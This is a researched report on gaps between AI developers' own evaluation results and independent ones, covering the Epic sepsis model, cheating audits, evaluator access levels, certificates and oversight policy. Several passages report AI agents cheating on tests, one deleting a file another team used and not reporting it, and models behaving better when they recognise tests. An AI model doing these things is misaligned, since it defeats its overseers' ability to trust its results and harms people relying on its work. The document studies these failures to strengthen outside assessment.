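
### The Epic sepsis model

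Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

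Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model had an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight to find one case. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, as it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

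Much of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on this test by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

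Another Michigan study of the same model found that its accuracy depended heavily on timing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, little better than chance, when they used only predictions from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Hospitals most need a warning at that early stage.

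Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. Hospitals can also tune the new version on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems.

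| Version | Who tested it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Epic | 0.76–0.83 |
| Original | Singh and colleagues, one health system | 0.63 |
| Original | Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Version 2 | Epic, three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Version 2 | Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |

For version 2, the outside results were close to Epic's at two health systems and better at the other two. The closer agreement probably comes partly from the shared definition of sepsis and partly from local tuning, which all four had done.

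Despite a good AUC, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. The score needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count result, which removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases counted as misses, the model would have caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there, not 60%.

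In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

### When the data come from somewhere else

Developers often test a model on data from the same places that supplied its training data. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of software that recognises standard views in fetal ultrasound images. Only 27 studies (35%) tested the software on data from a centre that had not contributed to its training. On that data, accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points, and the middle half of the falls were between 3.1 and 11.8 points.

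Average accuracy across the studies that the reviewers could pool was 93%. At that accuracy, a fall of 6.4 points would nearly double the error rate, from 7% to 13.4%. The software's confidence also became less reliable when the equipment, stage of pregnancy or image quality changed, with the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy rising from 0.08 to 0.17.

These figures compare results on data from different places, not results from different testers. Developers can test their own software on another hospital's data, so accuracy can fall even if the same people run both tests. The bank can't subtract six points from every supplier's figure, because almost two-thirds of the studies had no result from another centre, and their software might have lost more or less accuracy. Ultrasound images are also very different from customers' questions.

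A lower result at a new site doesn't necessarily mean the model is worse than its developer reported. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) studied 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new heart valve through a catheter. They trained a model on data from four hospitals to predict death within 30 days and tested it on the fifth. They did this five times, holding out a different hospital each time. In four of the five cases, the model did worse at the held-out hospital than in its internal test.

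The researchers then gave more weight to outside patients who resembled those at the other four hospitals, to make the two groups alike. The gap shrank or disappeared for three of the four hospitals, which suggests that it came mostly from differences between patients. It remained for the fourth, where the model may have been less reliable than its internal test indicated. At every hospital, predictions were markedly worse for patients unlike those in the training data, which an acceptable average could hide.

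If a model will be used only at the hospitals that supplied its training data, poor results on unusual patients elsewhere may matter little. But a buyer is in the position of the outside hospital. If a supplier's assistant scores 95% at other banks and 89% at the buyer's bank because customers there ask harder questions, the supplier's figure may be accurate, but those customers will still get wrong answers to 11% of their questions.

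### Other reasons for the gap

Two testers can also get different figures from the same patients if they define sepsis differently. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they used.

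*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of evaluating the same model. The first used one score per hospital stay, which was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest score of the whole stay for the others. This gave an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every genuine one. When predictions were assessed hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62 and false alerts rose to 24 for every genuine one. The hourly figures are closer to what a doctor who receives the alerts would experience.

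The size of that fall may not be typical, because the three hospitals in the study used a version not tuned to their patients. Wong and colleagues also assessed individual predictions, whose AUCs fell much less, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.75–0.86. Still, one buyer could read that this product scores 0.94 and another that it scores 0.62, even if neither group of researchers made a mistake. The bank should likewise check whether a supplier counts correct replies or fully correct conversations.

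Tuning a system to a fixed set of test questions raises its score in the developer's tests but not in independent ones. This may explain part of the gap Young found between filters' results on public prompts and on new ones.

Selective reporting can produce a gap without any tuning. Suppose a supplier's assistant would correctly answer 94% of all relevant questions, and the supplier tests it on ten sets of 200 questions. By chance alone, the best of the ten scores will typically be about 96.5%. If the supplier publishes only that score, an outsider who tests the same assistant once will probably get a lower one. The bank can ask how many tests the supplier ran and request all the results.

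Developers and independent testers may also test different configurations. A hospital that tests an untuned sepsis model is not checking the developer's figure for a tuned one, and a bank that tests a filter at its default setting is not checking the vendor's result at the strictest setting.

Finally, a maker benefits when its own product tests well. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, for the same reasons that companies can't audit their own accounts. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues work for Forum AI, a company that develops independent evaluations, so they have an interest in this conclusion too. A maker also has reasons not to exaggerate, including the risk of a false advertising case.

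The Epic case suggests that internal and independent results can differ without dishonesty. Epic's figure was correct under its own definition, but that definition favoured the model. Incentives can influence such choices, and a reader who checks only the arithmetic won't notice. Incentives don't explain every gap, though. Singapore's and South Korea's AI safety institutes had no product to sell, yet they sometimes got quite different results from the same model and tasks.

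### Language models and agents

Few internal and outside tests of language models use closely matched methods. For example, OpenAI's internal test of GPT-6 Astra and its test with Gray Swan's attacks used different attacks and counted successes differently, so comparing their results doesn't measure the effect of independence.

Cheating can inflate scores on tests of hacking skill. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates near 100% on the Cybench benchmark. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, says the system card included no audit for cheating. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Some had looked up published solutions. Telling the models not to cheat, and that cheating would mean automatic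 failure, reduced it substantially, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

These averages cover many models, so they can't show how much Anthropic's figure for one model would fall after an audit. Outside auditors also disagree with one another. NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of its Cybench logs, but it searched records collected for other purposes and warned that it could have missed cases.

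Government institutes sometimes test a configuration that customers can't use. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards switched off. Both models succeeded. In its announcement, the institute said the results support OpenAI's own rating of the models' cyber capabilities as "Critical", so the internal and independent judgements agree in this case. The institute cautions that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on, so a bank can't use them to judge how well those safeguards work.

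In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

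Cheating rates for the 20 models ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also differed between models from the same developer, such as Google's Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%). The bank therefore needs results for the model it plans to use, even if the developer's earlier models did well.

Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios. A rate of 0.8% could mean that the model cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. If the bank's assistant will do work like that scenario, the average greatly understates the risk.

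No developer appears to have published its own result on the same test. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data, which also makes the test hard for others to repeat. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the company's own safety evaluations, but a cheating rate from different tasks would not be comparable. Readers can therefore use the tracker to compare models, but not to tell whether developers understate cheating.

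Other outside testers have also found cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 on cybersecurity tasks. That figure can't be used to check Gray Swan's ranking, because the tasks were different and GPT-5.4 is older than the models at the top of the ranking.

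### NIST's tests on hidden data

A public testing service could provide comparable outside results for many models. NIST launched one in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which participation is voluntary. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party that hosts tests on data it doesn't release, so that developers can't train on it. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data.

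AITE started with three tests, and its published results cover one unnamed example model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on measurements from quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on whether software has correctly identified variants in a human genome, and 3,000 on whether video frames show a public safety event.

NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives a 95% confidence interval for each score. On the genome test, the model's average error rate was 0.561 (interval 0.549 to 0.572). This is slightly worse than guessing, since the measure weights the two kinds of error equally and random yes-or-no answers would score about 0.5. Buyers would not learn this from a developer that described its model only as strong at reading scientific images.

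None of the three tests resembles customer service at a bank. NIST also warns readers in its *FAQs* not to expect results on its tasks to carry over to new data and tasks, and says that it does not endorse products. The bank could in principle submit its own dataset of customer questions, but NIST plans to accept very few additional tests in the current phase, and the test would cover models without the bank's documents, filters and permission layer.

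### What a deploying company can find out

Direct evidence about enterprise assistants is very thin. At most five of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had both published internal safety results and third-party testing data, and the two may not have come from comparable tests. For assistants like the bank's, there seems to be no equivalent of the Epic studies, in which outsiders tested a widely used product at several organisations and compared the results with its maker's figures. Nobody can therefore say whether independent results for such products are usually lower, or by how much.

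The bank can still measure the gap for its own system. Before deciding whether to use Epic's model, the hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study ran it and stored its scores without showing them to clinicians. The bank could run the vendor's filter on live messages in the same way, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Staff would label a sample of those messages and add deliberate tests.

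If the results are worse than the vendor's, the bank can look for the cause by changing one part of the test at a time. Suppose the vendor says that its filter catches 99% of violations, and the bank gets these results:

| Test | Violations caught |
|---|---|
| The vendor's published result | 99% |
| The bank repeats the vendor's test with the same settings | 98% |
| The bank switches to the settings it will use | 95% |
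| The bank replaces the vendor's cases with its own | 88% |
| The bank applies its own definition of a violation | 81% |

Only the first fall, of one point, could suggest a fault in the vendor's reporting, and it may be due to chance. The other 17 points come from differences between the vendor's test and the bank's intended use. The sizes of the steps can depend on the order of the changes, so the bank should treat them as rough guides to what needs repair. The bank might recover some of the three points by changing the settings, but it would probably need a filter that can enforce the bank's own policy to recover the last seven. If the vendor won't share its test cases, even under a confidentiality agreement, the bank can't tell whether the original 99% was correct, but it can still use the 81% to decide whether to launch.

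## What makes an outside assessment independent and informative?

An outside assessment is independent only if the assessor has no stake in the result, and informative only if the assessor can also see enough of the system to find its faults. A university researcher with an ordinary account on a bank's app may be fully independent but able to test very little. A consultant who can read every log may find much more, but may also be hoping for another contract. The bank could say "Independent testing confirmed robustness" in either case, so that statement alone doesn't show how independent the assessor was or how much they could test.

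### Four meanings of "independent"

A summary may use the word for a separate team inside the company, a tester the company pays, an accredited auditor, or a party with no commercial tie to the company. The usual arrangements differ as follows:

| Assessor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may publish | What the company can do if it dislikes the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | The company | The company's managers and policies | The company | Reassign or dismiss the staff |
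| Paid tester | The company or its supplier | The client, by contract | Usually the client | Hire someone else next time |
| Accredited auditor | The company | A published standard, though the company usually chooses which systems to include | Usually the company | Change auditors |
| Party with no commercial tie | Taxpayers, a university or a charity | The assessor | The assessor, unless an access agreement forbids it | Withdraw access |

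An internal team usually has the best access and knows the business. Banking supervisors expect it to have enough standing to object, which they call "effective challenge", but its work is still internal validation.

The value of a paid assessment depends largely on the contract. Suppose the vendor of the bank's filter pays a security firm to compare the filter with three rival products. The firm may run every test honestly, but the comparison will still favour the vendor if the vendor chooses the attacks, tunes its own filter to them and leaves the rivals at their default settings. A vendor with the right to withhold results can also report them selectively. If all four filters were equally good, a vendor that paid for three separate tests and published only those it won would have about a 58% chance of at least one win to advertise.

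Commercial ties don't always keep bad results private. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes the coding test in which most attempts by Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded. But Anthropic chose to publish that result, and readers can't know which results other developers left out. Readers should also know that several AI developers supported Gray Swan's 2025 competition and that Gray Swan now publishes a ranking of developers' models, though this tie doesn't show that the ranking is biased.

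An accredited auditor works for the company it audits, but a separate body has checked its competence and impartiality and can withdraw the accreditation. The client can't rewrite the standard, but it can narrow the audit, for example by including the software that stores customers' conversations and leaving out the assistant that answers customers.

Public institutes and universities come closest to full independence, but many need a company's permission to test its system. Even if the company can't dismiss them, it may still refuse them access to its next model. Assessors are in a stronger position when they already have the system. The Michigan researchers, for example, could test Epic's sepsis model because their own hospitals ran it and held the patients' records.

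The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, says outside assessments, "where appropriate", can confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and supplement a developer's expertise. A paid specialist can supply expertise without being independent. A bank that hires one to find faults before launch may get what it needs, but it shouldn't present the work to customers as independent confirmation.

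Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, argues that vague terms let companies carry out box-ticking exercises that look rigorous but ignore real risks. Bogen's team sorted hundreds of assessment methods by scope, from open-ended red teaming to tests of a single metric, and by independence, from internal reviews to adversarial outside audits. Each approach sacrifices some access for credibility or some credibility for access, and Bogen concludes that no single method is enough.

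### What each level of access can support

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three things an outside evaluator may or may not get: access to the model, information about it and time. It divides access to the model into three levels. Black-box access lets evaluators send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible words or the responses of its safety filters. White-box access lets them examine and change the model's internal activity.

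Their framework concerns tests for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, not products like the bank's assistant. The same distinctions can be adapted to the bank:

| What the assessor can use | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The app, as a customer | That a particular failure is possible, or that testers found none with a stated effort | Which layer prevented harm |
| A test copy, with guardrails on and off | How much harm the guardrails prevent in the tests | Whether the copy matches the live system |
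| The bank's internal records | Whether the reported figures match the tests, and whether the bank left any out | Failures that nobody at the bank tested for |
| The model's internals | Signs of hidden behaviour that ordinary prompts don't reveal | How the bank's filters, documents and tools change that behaviour |

An assessor who uses only the app can prove that a fault exists by repeating it in front of the bank's staff. Showing that a fault is rare is much harder, partly because services often limit how many messages an account can send. If the bank's app accepted 50 test messages a day, one tester could send 250 in a working week. Even if every attack failed, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate would be 1.2%, assuming independent attempts. Twenty working days without a successful attack would lower the limit to 0.3%.

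Charnock and colleagues' definition of black-box access includes switching filters on and off and using a version of the model without safety training. Both help an evaluator find out whether a model can't do something harmful or just refuses to. For the bank, comparing results with the filters on and off would show how much the filters add. It wouldn't always show which layer stopped a request, because a refusal by the model and a block by a filter can look identical in the app. To find out, the assessor needs each filter's response, which counts as grey-box access and may require the filter vendor's consent.

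Internal records let an assessor check claims that testing alone can't settle. The assessor of the bank's guardrails could check the logs to see whether the 500 adversarial prompts were variants of 50 templates, and whether the bank ran the test several times and reported the best result. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype from Carnegie Mellon University in which assessors map who is responsible for each stage of a system's life, interview those people, and then rate both the process and the quality of its outcomes.

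Companies can share very different amounts of this information. In an example given by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI told METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is useful because a false one could later embarrass the company, but METR couldn't check it without seeing the results. Full reports and transcripts would let an evaluator tell whether a low score on a test of dangerous abilities came from a real limit of the model or from poor testing.

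White-box access matters most for finding faults that rarely show up in outputs, such as a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for developers, argues that outside evaluators need this access because some models can recognise tests and behave better during them. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models. The bank can't grant this access to a model it bought, so it would have to ask the developer whether anyone has looked for hidden behaviour.

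Time also limits what an assessor can do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about one week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. With a longer period, though, the developer may change the model before release and leave the evaluators with results for an old version.

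Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three overall levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps in ability, or when the result decides the launch |

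They believe that AL1 supports only basic assurance and that developers could offer AL2 now. More of one element can partly make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator who can see word probabilities needs fewer samples for an equally precise estimate, which helps when time is short. But one element can't fully replace another, since even extensive documentation doesn't make a backdoor easy to find through prompts alone.

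The levels are a proposal based on public information and one reading of the EU code. Charnock and colleagues did not measure how many more faults evaluators find at each level, so a buyer can't tell how much more reliable an AL2 assessment is than an AL1 assessment. The labels are still more useful than the word "independent", because they show what the assessor could have found.

Developers have reason to limit access, because an evaluator could leak a filter's weaknesses or work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a record of what each evaluator opened. The bank could similarly give an assessor a test copy with invented customers and close the account when the contract ends.

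### Keeping both the model and the test questions secret

An outside evaluation can expose both the evaluator's and the developer's secrets. If evaluators send private test questions to a developer's servers, the developer can read them and may train its next model on them. If the developer hands over the model instead, it risks losing its most valuable property. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this the problem of mutual privacy and argue, in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, that current arrangements don't solve it and protect evaluators particularly poorly.

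One possible solution is a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer and the evaluator first check which program is running there. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. The enclave releases only what they agreed to release, such as a score. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot of evaluations in cryptographically secure environments. Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at once.

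Secrecy can also make a test harder to check. If the parties see only a score, nobody can read the answers and notice a faulty answer key or a broken prompt template. Earlier evaluators found both problems only by looking at raw results. The parties could agree to release a small random sample of transcripts. They would also need a way to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one customers use.

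The bank has a smaller version of this problem. When it tests the vendor's filter through the vendor's online service, the vendor receives every test message. The bank can forbid the vendor by contract to keep or train on the messages, but it would have difficulty detecting a breach. As with its own builders, the bank could hold back a second set of messages for the final decision.

### What certificates attest

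Suppliers often answer questions about independent testing with a certificate. Three that a buyer of an AI agent may encounter cover quite different things.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | How an organisation manages its AI | A service provider's controls, mainly for security | The controls around an AI agent, with technical tests of the agent |
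| What the buyer receives | A certificate | An auditor's report | A certificate, with tests repeated every quarter |
| Who oversees the assessor | Usually a national accreditation body | The accounting profession and its regulators | Apparently AIUC, the company behind the standard |
| What the buyer still has to find out | Whether the product works | Whether the agent gives correct answers | Whether the agent works with the buyer's own data, rules and customers |

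ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. Auditors check, for example, whether an organisation assesses the risks of its AI, assigns responsibility for them and corrects problems it finds. The standard sets no minimum accuracy or maximum miss rate. The vendor whose filter caught only 81% of violations under the bank's definition could therefore properly be certified. The certificate would still be some evidence that the vendor has a process for handling the bank's complaint.

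SOC 2, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), covers security and, if the provider chooses, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report gives an auditor's opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions. A buyer learns much more from the full report than from a badge on a website. The report may also name controls the customer has to operate, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave, and the auditor's opinion assumes that the customer does so.

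AIUC-1 comes closest to testing the product. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also arranges insurance for AI agents. An insurer that pays for failures has good reason to want strict tests, but a company that promotes a standard benefits when more agents pass. AIUC also appears to approve the auditors itself, so a buyer should ask who would act if an auditor were too lenient, and whether the auditor or AIUC ran the technical tests.

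In 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the offering a promising step, but adds that better methods can't guarantee a credible result unless the assessors are also competent and independent. Desai runs Schellman, an assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance.

Quarterly testing is clearly better than a single test, because agents and attacks change quickly. But if a provider replaces the model at a random point in the quarter, the latest results will be out of date for about six and a half weeks on average. The bank should ask whether a change of model triggers a new test. It should also read the scope statement of any certificate, since one for the vendor's general office software would not cover the filter.

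### The White House accord and its critics

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control for the most advanced models. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, and have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

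The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

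Desai welcomed the accord but objected that it doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In one of Desai's examples, a firm helps design a developer's safety controls, later tests them within a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. Customers might take that report as approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, published methods and independent checks on their work.

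Schellman would probably gain business from such rules, and qualification requirements could shut out university researchers or small security firms that are good at finding faults. Desai accepts that accountants and technical evaluators each lack some of the other's skills, and warns against making assessments too expensive for small developers. Desai's objection still fits the reported terms of the accord, which require an "independent" assessor without specifying whom the assessor must be independent of. Wheeler (2026), who has no assessments to sell, makes a similar criticism in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, arguing that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

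Other criticism concerns what assessors do once they have access. Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) five days before the accord, when leading developers had already promised outside evaluators access. The paper asks how to make the results useful. An assessor could spend a month with full access to the bank's assistant and produce no evidence about unauthorised transfers if every test concerned offensive language. In October, Aswad (2026) likewise questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation would create meaningful oversight.

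In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. Companies rarely make structured claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. The bank's problem is easier, provided it makes claims specific enough to test. An outsider can't verify that the assistant is "robust", but can find out whether any transfer above €500 went through without a second check.

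Legislators and companies also disagree about who should do the assessing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes proposals for audits of particular uses, certification of models by competing private organisations, a single testing body, government approval before release and outside assessors who work inside AI companies. Developers might choose the most lenient of the competing certifiers. A single body would prevent that, but any mistake in its methods would affect every assessment. Assessors inside a company would see more, but might come to depend on it.

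The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that campaigns for digital rights, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The organisation's companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), says outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. It adds that the problem of reliable measurement is still unsolved, so even an entirely independent assessor can use a poor test.

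### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An accurate outside assessment does little good if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, November 2026) looked for public evidence of how AI developers respond to such assessments. It covered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about the most advanced models.

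The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86.0%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

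The 86% may include problems that companies repaired, because a developer that fixed a fault quietly, or announced the repair without mentioning the evaluators, would count as not having responded. Companies often have reasons to keep quiet, since a detailed notice can help attackers who still have access to an older version. Evaluators may also report some faults privately before a model's release, and those the developer repairs at that stage may never appear in a public report. But a documented response doesn't prove that the repair worked.

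The figure is good evidence for the narrower point that someone outside a company usually can't find out whether it acted on a published finding. Casper and colleagues contrast this with oversight of food, medicines, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Their findings concern the developers of leading models, and nobody seems to have done a similar study of companies that deploy assistants like the bank's.

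### Do dependent evaluators give companies cover?

Some critics think that outside evaluation can make matters worse. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, Gabriel Alfour argues that evaluators are in practice subordinate to the AI companies because they depend on the companies for access to the models. In Alfour's account, the relationship stays friendly until a result calls for something the company doesn't want to do. *Evaluating AI capabilities*, by Torchbearer Community, a group Alfour co-founded, adds that companies control when tests happen and the terms of confidentiality agreements, and that evaluators and developers share staff and culture. Even a trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it, and the group sees no meaningful rules that would stop a model because of a bad evaluation. A company could then cite its evaluators as a sign of responsibility without having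 to give anything up.

Not all evaluators depend on developers. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that Redwood relies little on official relationships with AI companies, and that losing them would be unwelcome but wouldn't threaten its existence. An organisation in that position can publish a harsh finding without risking its survival, though it may have to work with less access.

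In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim argues that evaluations are worth doing even though they give policymakers imperfect information, because the usual alternative is policy without evidence. Manheim also says readers need to know who the evaluators were, what they did and how, and what the outputs were, but many AI companies don't release enough for anyone to tell.

Manheim's argument works only if readers treat weak evidence as weak. If the bank's executives went ahead with the launch because of an assessor's report that covered little, and would have delayed it without the report, the report did harm. Alfour's argument is strongest where evaluation is voluntary and a bad result has no consequence. The Belfer Center's study gives it some support, since the researchers rarely found a documented response, but the study doesn't show that developers would have behaved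 better if nobody had evaluated their models.

A bank that buys AI has more power than most safety evaluators, because it can refuse to buy or launch. It can make the assessment affect that decision by agreeing in advance which findings would stop the launch, and by letting the assessor report directly to the board's risk committee. The contract could give the assessor the right to correct any public statement that misrepresents the findings, and the fee should be the same whatever the result.

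The bank should also pay the assessor to return and test its fixes. Suppose the assessor gets round the €500 rule by splitting a transfer in two, and the bank changes the rule to cover each day's total. The assessor should then repeat the original attack and try obvious variations, such as one transfer just before midnight and another just after, because the board would learn very little from a note that the bank had "addressed" the finding.

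## What do supervisors and laws accept as evidence?

Supervisors and laws rarely set a minimum accuracy or a maximum miss rate for AI systems. They mostly describe what kinds of evidence a company should hold and who should examine it, and leave the company to decide how much is enough. The most developed rules are in US banking, which used statistical models to make loans long before it had chatbots.

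### US guidance on bank models

From 2011, US banks managed their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no interval and ties the amount of work to the risk.

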